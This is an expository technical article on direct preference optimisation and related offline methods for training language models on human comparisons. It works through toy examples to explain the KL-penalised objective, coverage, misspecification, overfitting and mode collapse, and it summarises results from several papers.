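# Offline preference optimisation of language models and mode collapse

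## Preference data, reward models and the penalised objective

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on a fixed collection of human judgements about which of two responses is better. The best-known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3, a model that only continues text, into one that follows instructions. A common complaint about both kinds of preference training is mode collapse, in which the model concentrates on a few kinds of answer although other good ones exist. Some researchers have tried to prevent this with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models that learn to produce each object in proportion to its reward instead of maximising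 reward.

Whether the complaint is fair depends on which distribution over responses is optimal for the training objective, whether training reaches that distribution, and what people find when they measure trained models. Discussions tend to blur these three questions. The vocabulary for all of them comes from RLHF.

### Responses as probabilities, comparisons as data

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of these:

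π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36.

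These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A 200-token response in which every token had probability 0.9 would have a probability below one in a billion. Programs therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Because any single long response is so improbable, it is usually more useful to describe variety in terms of modes, which are groups of similar responses that together have substantial probability or reward.

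A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the answers of many language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The rejected response is just "Jacob Zuma". The chosen response names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check a current source. The triple doesn't record whether the person chose this response for its correctness, its length or its caveat, or how strongly they preferred it. It also contains no information about responses the person never saw.

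### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF usually has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes them for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the recipe standard. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and training raises the probability of those responses. The resulting model is the starting point for further training, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, π_ref, for measuring how far that training moves the model.

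In the second stage, people compare responses. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy. Pairs from the same prompt are also highly correlated, so they contain less information than their number suggests. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one dataset, this correlation caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step prevented the overfitting.

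A reward model is a network, trained on the comparisons, that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x,y). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a simple way to build one, in which a pretrained language model processes the prompt and the response, and a linear layer maps its internal representation at the last token to a number. Although the reward model is trained on pairs of responses, it scores each response separately.

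What connects scores to comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A toy case makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
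|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 |

A and B are distinct answers that are nearly equally good, such as two promising but different plots for a short story. C is the ordinary plot that the reference policy produces half the time, and D is a bad one. The gap between A and C is 1.0, so a labeller prefers A to C with probability σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. The labeller prefers A to D with probability 0.88, and A to B with probability only 0.525.

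Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset. If 73 of 100 labellers chose A over C, the best-fitting gap between their rewards would be log(73/27), or about 0.99.

Only the gap matters to this loss. Add 10 to all four rewards and A has 12 while C has 11, yet every preference probability stays where it was. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since any term f(x) cancels:

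(r(x,y_w) + f(x)) − (r(x,y_l) + f(x)) = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparisons within prompts cannot establish that a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Ouyang and colleagues removed the ambiguity by shifting the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Doubling all the rewards, however, would change the predicted preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two responses' rewards differ by 1, it would raise the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 0.73 to 0.88.

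The model treats all annotators as if they shared one preference mechanism, as Liu and colleagues point out. This assumption matters for diversity. A 52.5% preference for A over B might mean that everyone finds them about equal or that two camps of similar size have strong, opposite preferences, and the fitted rewards would be the same in either case.

### Reinforcement learning, online and offline

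In the third stage, the policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. InstructGPT-style training usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Xiao and Zhu count four models in the process: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the future reward from a partial response. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the value model, which is much of its appeal.

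This kind of training is online, meaning that it scores responses sampled from the model as it learns. Offline training uses a fixed dataset and never samples from the changing model. InstructGPT mixed the two. Its policy learned online from a reward model's scores, but most of the human comparisons were of outputs from the earlier, supervised models. Zhao and colleagues separate this distinction from the related one between on-policy learning, where the training responses come from the current policy, and off-policy learning, where they come from elsewhere. Standard DPO is both offline and off-policy.

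It is not settled whether online or offline training works better. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several papers suggesting that online training often gives better results. *CroCo* (2026) compared the two directly on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B and found that offline DPO did better, while an online version stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout training. It attributes the online result to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit features that the reward model overrates. This evidence is limited to one model and one language, but it shows that fresh samples do not always help.

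### Entropy, KL divergence and temperature

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

Entropy is zero when the policy always gives the same response and highest when all responses are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the reference policy in the toy case has entropy 1.22, and the maximum for four responses is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Its value depends on which of the two does the averaging, as the formulas in *FlowCPO* (2026) make plain. Reverse KL averages over the model in training, and forward KL over the fixed distribution that serves as the target or reference:

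Reverse: KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Forward: KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref(y|x) log[π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions match, but otherwise they can differ greatly. A policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 from the reference policy. Its forward KL is infinite, because it gives zero probability to B, C and D, which the reference policy sometimes produces. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL, while supervised fine-tuning, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, minimises a forward KL from the human demonstrations.

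Researchers often call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, but the second label applies only when the model cannot represent the whole target. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation whose argument here is general, considers a target made of several separate clusters and a model that can reproduce only one of them. Minimising reverse KL then selects the heaviest cluster, and the remaining divergence is −log of that cluster's weight. With clusters of weight 0.6 and 0.4, the model drops the smaller one and the remaining divergence is only 0.51. A model flexible enough to represent the whole target minimises either divergence by matching the target exactly.

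Sampling temperature is a separate control that applies when the model generates text and does not change its weights. At temperature T, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and values above 1 flatten it. At values near zero, the sampler nearly always picks the most likely token. If A to D were single tokens, sampling from the reference policy at T = 0.5 would raise the probability of C from 0.5 to about 0.74 and lower those of A and B from 0.2 to about 0.12 each.

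### The penalised objective

The third stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises, on average over prompts,

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)), with y sampled from π

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, weighted by the coefficient β. If one policy's KL divergence from the reference is one unit larger than another's, its average reward must be at least β higher to match the other's objective value. In practice, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes, training applies the penalty token by token, using the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities.

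Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also give this reason, since a reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. They add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Only this second reason would still apply if the reward model were perfect.

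The toy case with β set to zero shows why. Expected reward is then a weighted average of 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 0. Moving probability from B to A raises it by 0.1 per unit moved, and there is no penalty to offset the gain, so the maximum puts probability 1 on A. B gets probability 0, even though labellers would prefer A to B only 52.5% of the time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that pure reward maximisation ends with all probability on the best response, or on the tied best ones, even if the rewards capture human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible response. They also cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which maximising reward made samples less fluent and less varied.

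A positive β changes the ranking of policies. Here are three candidates for the toy case:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, unchanged | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Half A, half B | 1.95 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| Always A | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.84 | 1.92 |

At β = 1, neither change raises the reward enough to offset its penalty. At β = 0.1, the even split scores slightly higher than always answering A, but below about β = 0.07 always answering A scores higher. None of the three policies maximises the objective at these values of β. The policy that does has a closed form, which DPO uses as its starting point.

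How much the loss of B matters depends on the use. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation there is a case for caring only about the single best output. But they argue that a full distribution still carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often worse than one chosen by looking at many samples. For mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results from a reverse KL penalty than from a forward one on a small model, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than mathematical reasoning needs. Losing B matters more when a user wants several ideas, since five versions of A would be of little use. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, and one illustrative prompt is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for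 a career.

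## How direct preference optimisation relates to reward maximisation

The penalised objective of RLHF has an exact solution for each prompt. The formula for this solution normally gives the best policy for a known reward. DPO rearranges the formula to give the reward for which a known policy is best.

### Solving the penalised objective

For a single prompt x, writing out the KL penalty as an average turns the objective into

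J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β))]

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum fixes that. The sum is the partition function Z, and the result is the regularised optimum π*:

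Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

With these definitions the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser. Rafailov and colleagues take this result from earlier work. Their proof assumes that π can be any distribution, which matters below.

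Here is the calculation for the four responses of the toy case at β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | π_ref · exp(r) | Regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.478 | 34.6% |
| B | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.337 | 31.3% |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.359 | 31.8% |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 2.3% |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 4.27. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.60 and a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference policy, so it scores 1.45, compared with 1.28 for the reference policy.

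A and B gain probability and D nearly vanishes. C, the ordinary story plot, is still slightly more probable than B. B has almost twice C's reward, but C started with two and a half times B's probability. Korbak and colleagues were referring to this form when they described the KL penalty as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

Z is easy to compute by hand for four responses. For a real language model, the sum runs over every possible text, and even estimating it takes a lot of compute. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum through reinforcement learning, while DPO uses a loss that doesn't contain Z.

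### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model like any other such term:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

This expresses the labellers' preferences through two policies, with no reward model and no Z. What remains is to put the trainable policy π in the place of the unknown π* and fit it to the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model. That gives the DPO loss:

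L(π) = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

The average is over the triples in the dataset. Each triple needs only four numbers, the log-probabilities of two responses under two models.

The implicit reward of a policy is β log(π/π_ref). At the optimum of the toy case it is 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.45 for D. These are the original rewards minus log Z ≈ 1.45, so the differences between them are unchanged, and A's reward is still 1.0 higher than C's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be turned into exactly one function of the form β log(π/π_ref) by adding a term that depends only on the prompt. Rewards of this form can therefore represent any Bradley-Terry preferences.

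### What an update does

Writing r̂ for the implicit reward of the current policy, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))]

Training moves against the gradient, so each triple pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front weights each triple by the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. When training starts from the reference policy, all implicit rewards are initially zero, so every triple has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if the implicit reward later puts the chosen response ahead by 2, and rises to 0.88 if it puts the rejected response ahead by 2.

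This weighting determines where training stops. Suppose that 73 of 100 labellers chose A over C and the gap between the implicit rewards has reached 1.0. The 73 triples that favour A now have weight 0.27 each, and the 27 that favour C have weight 0.73 each. The two totals are equal, so the opposing updates cancel and the gap stops growing. If the labels were unanimous, there would be no opposing updates and the gap would keep growing, which is where DPO's overfitting starts.

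Rafailov and colleagues also tried removing the weight, so that training only raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. The resulting model produced incoherent text, including a summary of a Reddit post that consisted almost entirely of the word "when".

The DPO loss has no term that directly measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. PPO-style training applies a separate KL penalty at every step, whereas in DPO the coefficient β only scales the log-ratios. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), DPO's KL constraint holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the intermediate policies during training. Raheja and Pochhi think this is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

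### In what sense DPO maximises reward

DPO fits a statistical model to recorded choices. It is often said to maximise reward without a reward model, but this is wrong if taken literally, because DPO training does not score responses or optimise for a higher score.

Any policy that gives probability only to responses the reference policy can produce is the regularised optimum for its own implicit reward, r = β log(π/π_ref). Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives π again, with Z = 1. This holds for a DPO-trained policy however badly it was trained, so its optimality is informative only if the implicit reward matches, up to a constant for each prompt, the reward behind the labellers' choices. In that case, DPO and penalised RLHF have the same solution.

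That solution spreads probability across answers. In the toy case, the single best answer gets about a third of the probability, whereas plain reward maximisation would give it all of the probability.

There is some evidence that DPO can get close to the shared solution in practice. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings from the fine-tuned starting model and used the classifier to label pairs of them. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores. Two methods with the same solution can therefore train quite different models. The regularised optima give the best achievable reward at each level of divergence, so PPO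 must have stopped short of them even though it had the true reward.

However, the experiment was close to ideal for DPO, because the preferences came from a single scoring function and the compared responses came from the reference policy. Real preference data are not guaranteed to meet either condition.

### Preferences that no reward can produce

The derivation assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where they don't.

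Wills and colleagues start from a property of score differences. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a preference are the difference between two rewards. In the toy case, they are 1.0 for A over C, 1.0 for C over D, and −2.0 for D over A. The three values around this triangle sum to zero, as they would for any rewards. Wills and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the sum is zero for every triangle of responses, some reward function reproduces the preferences exactly.

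Cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to C, C to D, and D to A, break this rule, but consistently ranked preferences can break it too. Suppose half of the labellers have strong preferences, with rewards of 3, 0 and −3 for A, C and D, and the other half choose at random. Each half follows a Bradley-Terry model. Pooled together, 73% prefer A to C, 73% prefer C to D, and 75% prefer A to D. Given the first two figures, the rule requires the third to be 88%. With unlimited data and equal numbers of each comparison, the best DPO can do is predict roughly 67%, 67% and 80%.

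Wills and colleagues call the average squared triangle sum the triangle-curl, and use it to bound the gap between the lowest loss DPO can reach and the theoretical minimum. The upper bound has two parts. The first is the network's error in approximating the best available score function, which shrinks as the network grows. The second is 1/24 of the triangle-curl, which a larger network does not reduce. If all the true and predicted preference probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

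The floor therefore exists, but its height is rather uncertain, since at δ = 0.1 the triangle-curl term in the upper bound is 25 times the lower bound. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work, so practitioners cannot yet use the theory to determine how much it affects a given dataset.

RLHF with a standard reward model would fail in the same way, because the reward model also fits score differences and would produce the same 67%, 67% and 80%. Given full coverage and enough capacity, the two methods would still agree, but neither would recover the labellers' preferences, because no single reward would fit them.

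Wills and colleagues also show that a low DPO loss on a pair means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is higher than under the reference policy. The chosen response can still be the less likely of the two, and its probability can fall. In the toy case, labellers prefer C to D, yet at the exact optimum C falls from 50% to 31.8% and D from 10% to 2.3%. A drop in the probability of chosen responses during DPO training is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. Whether it is a problem depends on which responses gain the probability that they lose.

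### Responses that never appear in the data

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the responses in the dataset. Suppose that the toy dataset has comparisons of A with C and no others. The loss is then lowest whenever A is about 1.09 times as likely as C, and it is indifferent to everything else. These three policies have exactly the same loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Penalised objective at β = 1 |
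|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised optimum | 34.6% | 31.3% | 31.8% | 2.3% | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| Remainder on B | 10.9% | 79.1% | 10.0% | 0% | 1.82 | 0.96 |
| Remainder on D | 10.9% | 0% | 10.0% | 79.1% | 0.32 | −1.09 |

The last policy gives the bad answer four times out of five, and no measurement on the training data would reveal it.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) turn this into a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a policy might produce. They assume the compared responses come from the reference policy. Global coverage holds with constant C if no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Under that condition, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most a constant multiple of C·√ε, where ε is the implicit reward's average squared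 error over the reference policy's responses.

Without global coverage, there is no guarantee of any kind. The counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces. A DPO policy can give the other two implicit rewards that are only slightly too low and put the remaining probability on the third. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so its objective value is minus infinity.

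Online RLHF needs less coverage than DPO; in Song and colleagues' analysis, coverage only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The same comparisons give a reward model no more information about B and D than they give DPO, but the KL penalty protects RLHF because PPO-style training computes it on the policy's own samples. If the policy starts to produce D far more often than the reference policy did, D appears in the samples and the penalty grows. As long as the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF solution from the reference policy cannot exceed 2R/β. DPO does not sample from the policy, so a drift towards D goes undetected.

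It is harder to say how much this matters for actual language models. A language model normally gives every text at least a tiny probability, so the counterexample's infinite penalty is an idealisation. But the guarantee does not help in that case either, because C can still be huge. If the reference policy would write some 200-token response less than once in a billion tries, a policy that always writes it pushes C above a billion. The online result has a milder form of the same weakness, since Song and colleagues concede that its constant can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. The counterexample also shows only that a bad policy is compatible with accurate implicit rewards, not that DPO training would produce one.

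Their experiments suggest that the drift is more than a theoretical possibility. They built a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the offline data and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels and no reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models of two sizes and three random seeds each:

| Model | Method | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | KL from reference |
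|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Sampling from the policy cut the divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and the summaries improved. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on this task. Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may therefore not explain the whole advantage of online training, and that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

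Training a neural network also changes the probabilities of responses that the loss doesn't cover, because all responses share the same weights. Raising the probability of one polite refusal will probably raise that of others with similar wording. Song and colleagues isolated this effect in two small simulations. In the first, each of 100 responses had 16 numerical features, and the reward was a weighted sum of those features. DPO was trained on 10,000 comparisons among only the first 50 responses. Because of the features, it correctly lowered the average log-probability of the responses that had won comparisons and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data.

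The second simulation had 500 responses with nothing in common, and the data covered half of them. The average probability of the unseen half rose during training, although the data gave no basis for the increase, since the rewards of those responses could have been anything. Real language models presumably lie between these two cases. Good coverage therefore requires the dataset to determine which features make a response good, but the dataset need not contain every good response.

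### Policies that cannot express the optimum

The proof that π* is optimal assumed that the policy could be any distribution over responses. A language model has far fewer weights than possible responses, so it can express only some of these distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, because of this limit, DPO is no longer equivalent to RLHF, even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the dataset is unlimited, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

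The policies that a network can express correspond to a limited set of implicit rewards. If the true reward is in that set, DPO finds it. If not, DPO selects the reward in the set whose predicted preferences best fit the data. This fit weights each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data, so the selected reward depends on which pairs the labellers saw.

In one example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. The only way to make the first response more likely than the third is to raise θ, which also makes the second less likely.

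Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. Labellers prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO can match that only by raising θ. With β = 1, training ends near θ = 1, where the three probabilities are about 67%, 9% and 24%. The policy now favours the first response over the best one, whose probability has dropped from 33% to 9%, and the average reward has fallen from 2.0 to 1.85. If most comparisons had been between the first response and the second, θ would have fallen and the average reward would have risen.

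RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids this, even with the same one-number policy. It chooses the θ that maximises the penalised reward. The penalty is zero at θ = 0, so any move away from there must raise the average reward by at least as much as the penalty. DPO has no such safeguard, because its loss measures how accurate the policy's predictions about the recorded pairs are, without weighting responses by how often the policy would produce them.

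The reference policy in this example gives every response a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with C = 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. Despite appearances, this is compatible with the result of Song and colleagues, because they assumed that the implicit reward is accurate, and with a single θ it cannot be.

It is unclear how far a one-parameter example carries over to models with billions of parameters. Such models can fit preferences far more flexibly, and the general analysis relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays near its starting point. As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a separate adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty steers these numbers towards the part of the reward that does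 not affect the RLHF solution. The numbers can then account for what the policy cannot express, so the policy does not have to be distorted to fit it.

Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many disciplines. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on preference pairs from MMLU-Pro itself gave 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The gains fit the theory, but they do not show that DPO did worse because of limited expressiveness, since AuxDPO's extra free number per response could also absorb noise in individual labels.

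## Overfitting to a finite set of comparisons

A policy overfits when it fits the recorded comparisons more sharply than the underlying preferences warrant. Suppose that 73% of all labellers would prefer A to C, but the dataset holds the choices of only three, who all picked A. A policy that treats this preference as certain has overfitted. Mode collapse is a different fault, and either can occur without the other. Overfitting to a single comparison of A with D removes D, which matters little, and can leave A, B and C in place. Collapse can occur without overfitting in the toy case if the rewards are exactly right and β is 0.01, because the regularised optimum then gives A more than 99.99% of the probability.

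### Responses that win every comparison

For a single comparison, the DPO loss is −log σ(g), where g is the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is 0.69 at g = 0, 0.13 at g = 2 and 0.007 at g = 5, and it never reaches zero. Divided labels stop the gap from growing, but when one response wins every recorded comparison, a larger gap always means a lower loss. The gap affects the probabilities as follows:

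π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] · exp(g/β)

As g grows without limit, so does this ratio, and the probability of the rejected response goes to zero. With a larger β, a given gap changes the ratio less, but the limit is the same for every β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and concluded that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

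This can happen even when the true preferences are not deterministic. Suppose 80% of labellers would prefer the first response in a pair, but the dataset contains only one judgement of that pair. The recorded preference is then unanimous, and the DPO loss favours driving the rejected response's probability to zero. There is a one in five chance that the rejected response is the one most labellers would prefer. Extra labels reduce the problem only slowly, since five independent labellers would still be unanimous on 33% of such pairs, and ten on 11%.

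A policy can give the rejected response a tiny probability without overfitting. With an 80–20 preference and β = 1, a perfectly fitted policy would multiply the reference model's odds of the better response by 4. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, it would multiply them by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the better response won every recorded comparison, fitting the data perfectly would make this factor infinite.

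RLHF uses the same data, and fitting a unanimous pair exactly requires an infinite reward gap there too. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because reward models in practice underfit such pairs, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this accidental protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it. A real language model also shares weights between pairs, so conflicting judgements about similar responses should partly offset one another even if each pair occurs only once. The argument describes the result of minimising the loss when the network can fit every pair separately and training goes on long enough.

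### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues attribute the problem to how RLHF and DPO convert preferences into rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, maximising reward amounts to maximising the average log-odds of winning a comparison, and log-odds have no upper bound. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% adds about as much reward as raising one from 50% to 67%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), is named after the identity function because it uses the win rate itself as the reward.

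Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the data, and p(y ≻ μ|x) the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. With τ in the role of β, the formula for the regularised optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(p(y ≻ μ|x)/τ)

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the odds of one response against another can change by a factor of at most exp(1/τ).

Fitting this policy directly would require the win rates, which nobody knows. Write h(y,y′) for the gap in log-ratios between two responses:

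h(y,y′) = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]

At the optimum, h(y,y′) equals the difference between the win rates of y and y′, divided by τ, so one could train by minimising the squared error between the two sides of this equation. Azar and colleagues prove that if both responses were drawn independently from μ, replacing the difference in win rates with the recorded outcome (1 if y won, 0 if it lost) changes the loss only by a constant.

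Each recorded pair then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the target for h is 1/τ. With the rejected one first, it is 0. Swapping the responses only flips the sign of h, so the two squared errors are (h − 1/τ)² and h². Their average is (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, which gives the IPO loss:

L_IPO(π) = E[(h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2τ))²]

At τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e⁵ ≈ 148. Two responses that started equally likely would end at 99.3% and 0.7% if there were no others. If the gap exceeds 5, the loss rises again and training reduces the gap. At τ = 1 the factor is only 1.65, and the same two responses would end at 62% and 38%.

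IPO limits the damage from a chance result but does not remove it. If many labellers judged the 80–20 pair, the targets of +5 and −5 would average to a gap of 3, which multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by about 20. With a single label, the odds of the chosen response are multiplied by about 148, and one time in five that response is the one most labellers would reject.

The experiments accompanying the theory are very small bandit problems, in which there is no prompt and the policy chooses from a short list of actions. In the main one, a policy over three actions started uniform, and the data contained one comparison of each pair: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy always chose *a*, at every regularisation strength Azar and colleagues tried. The IPO policy stayed close to uniform when τ was large.

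A second experiment is meant to show that DPO eliminates an action that never wins, whereas IPO lowers its probability gradually. The dataset as printed contains only the other two actions, with one win each, so neither method's loss would act on the third. This is probably a misprint, since the reasoning holds for an action that appears only as a loser.

In another example, with four actions, DPO favoured an action that beats one alternative 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. IPO favoured an action that beats every alternative 75% of the time. The losses alone cannot explain this difference, because both rank actions by average win rate if all pairs are equally common and the reference policy is uniform. The average is 75% for the action IPO favoured and about 50% for the one DPO favoured. Perhaps the sampled comparisons were uneven.

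### When a single comparison misleads

IPO does nothing about responses missing from the data. Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that if one of three responses never appears, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, just as with DPO. Responses that appear only once or twice are harder to handle, because the data contain evidence about them that may be wrong.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a bandit with three actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The data cover the best action well, but a poor action appears in only one comparison. If the poor action's reward is 1 lower than its opponent's, it still wins 27% of the time, and the policy may then shift towards it. They prove that in some problems of this kind, DPO and IPO have at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy at any regularisation strength. The same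 holds for SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over a response's tokens.

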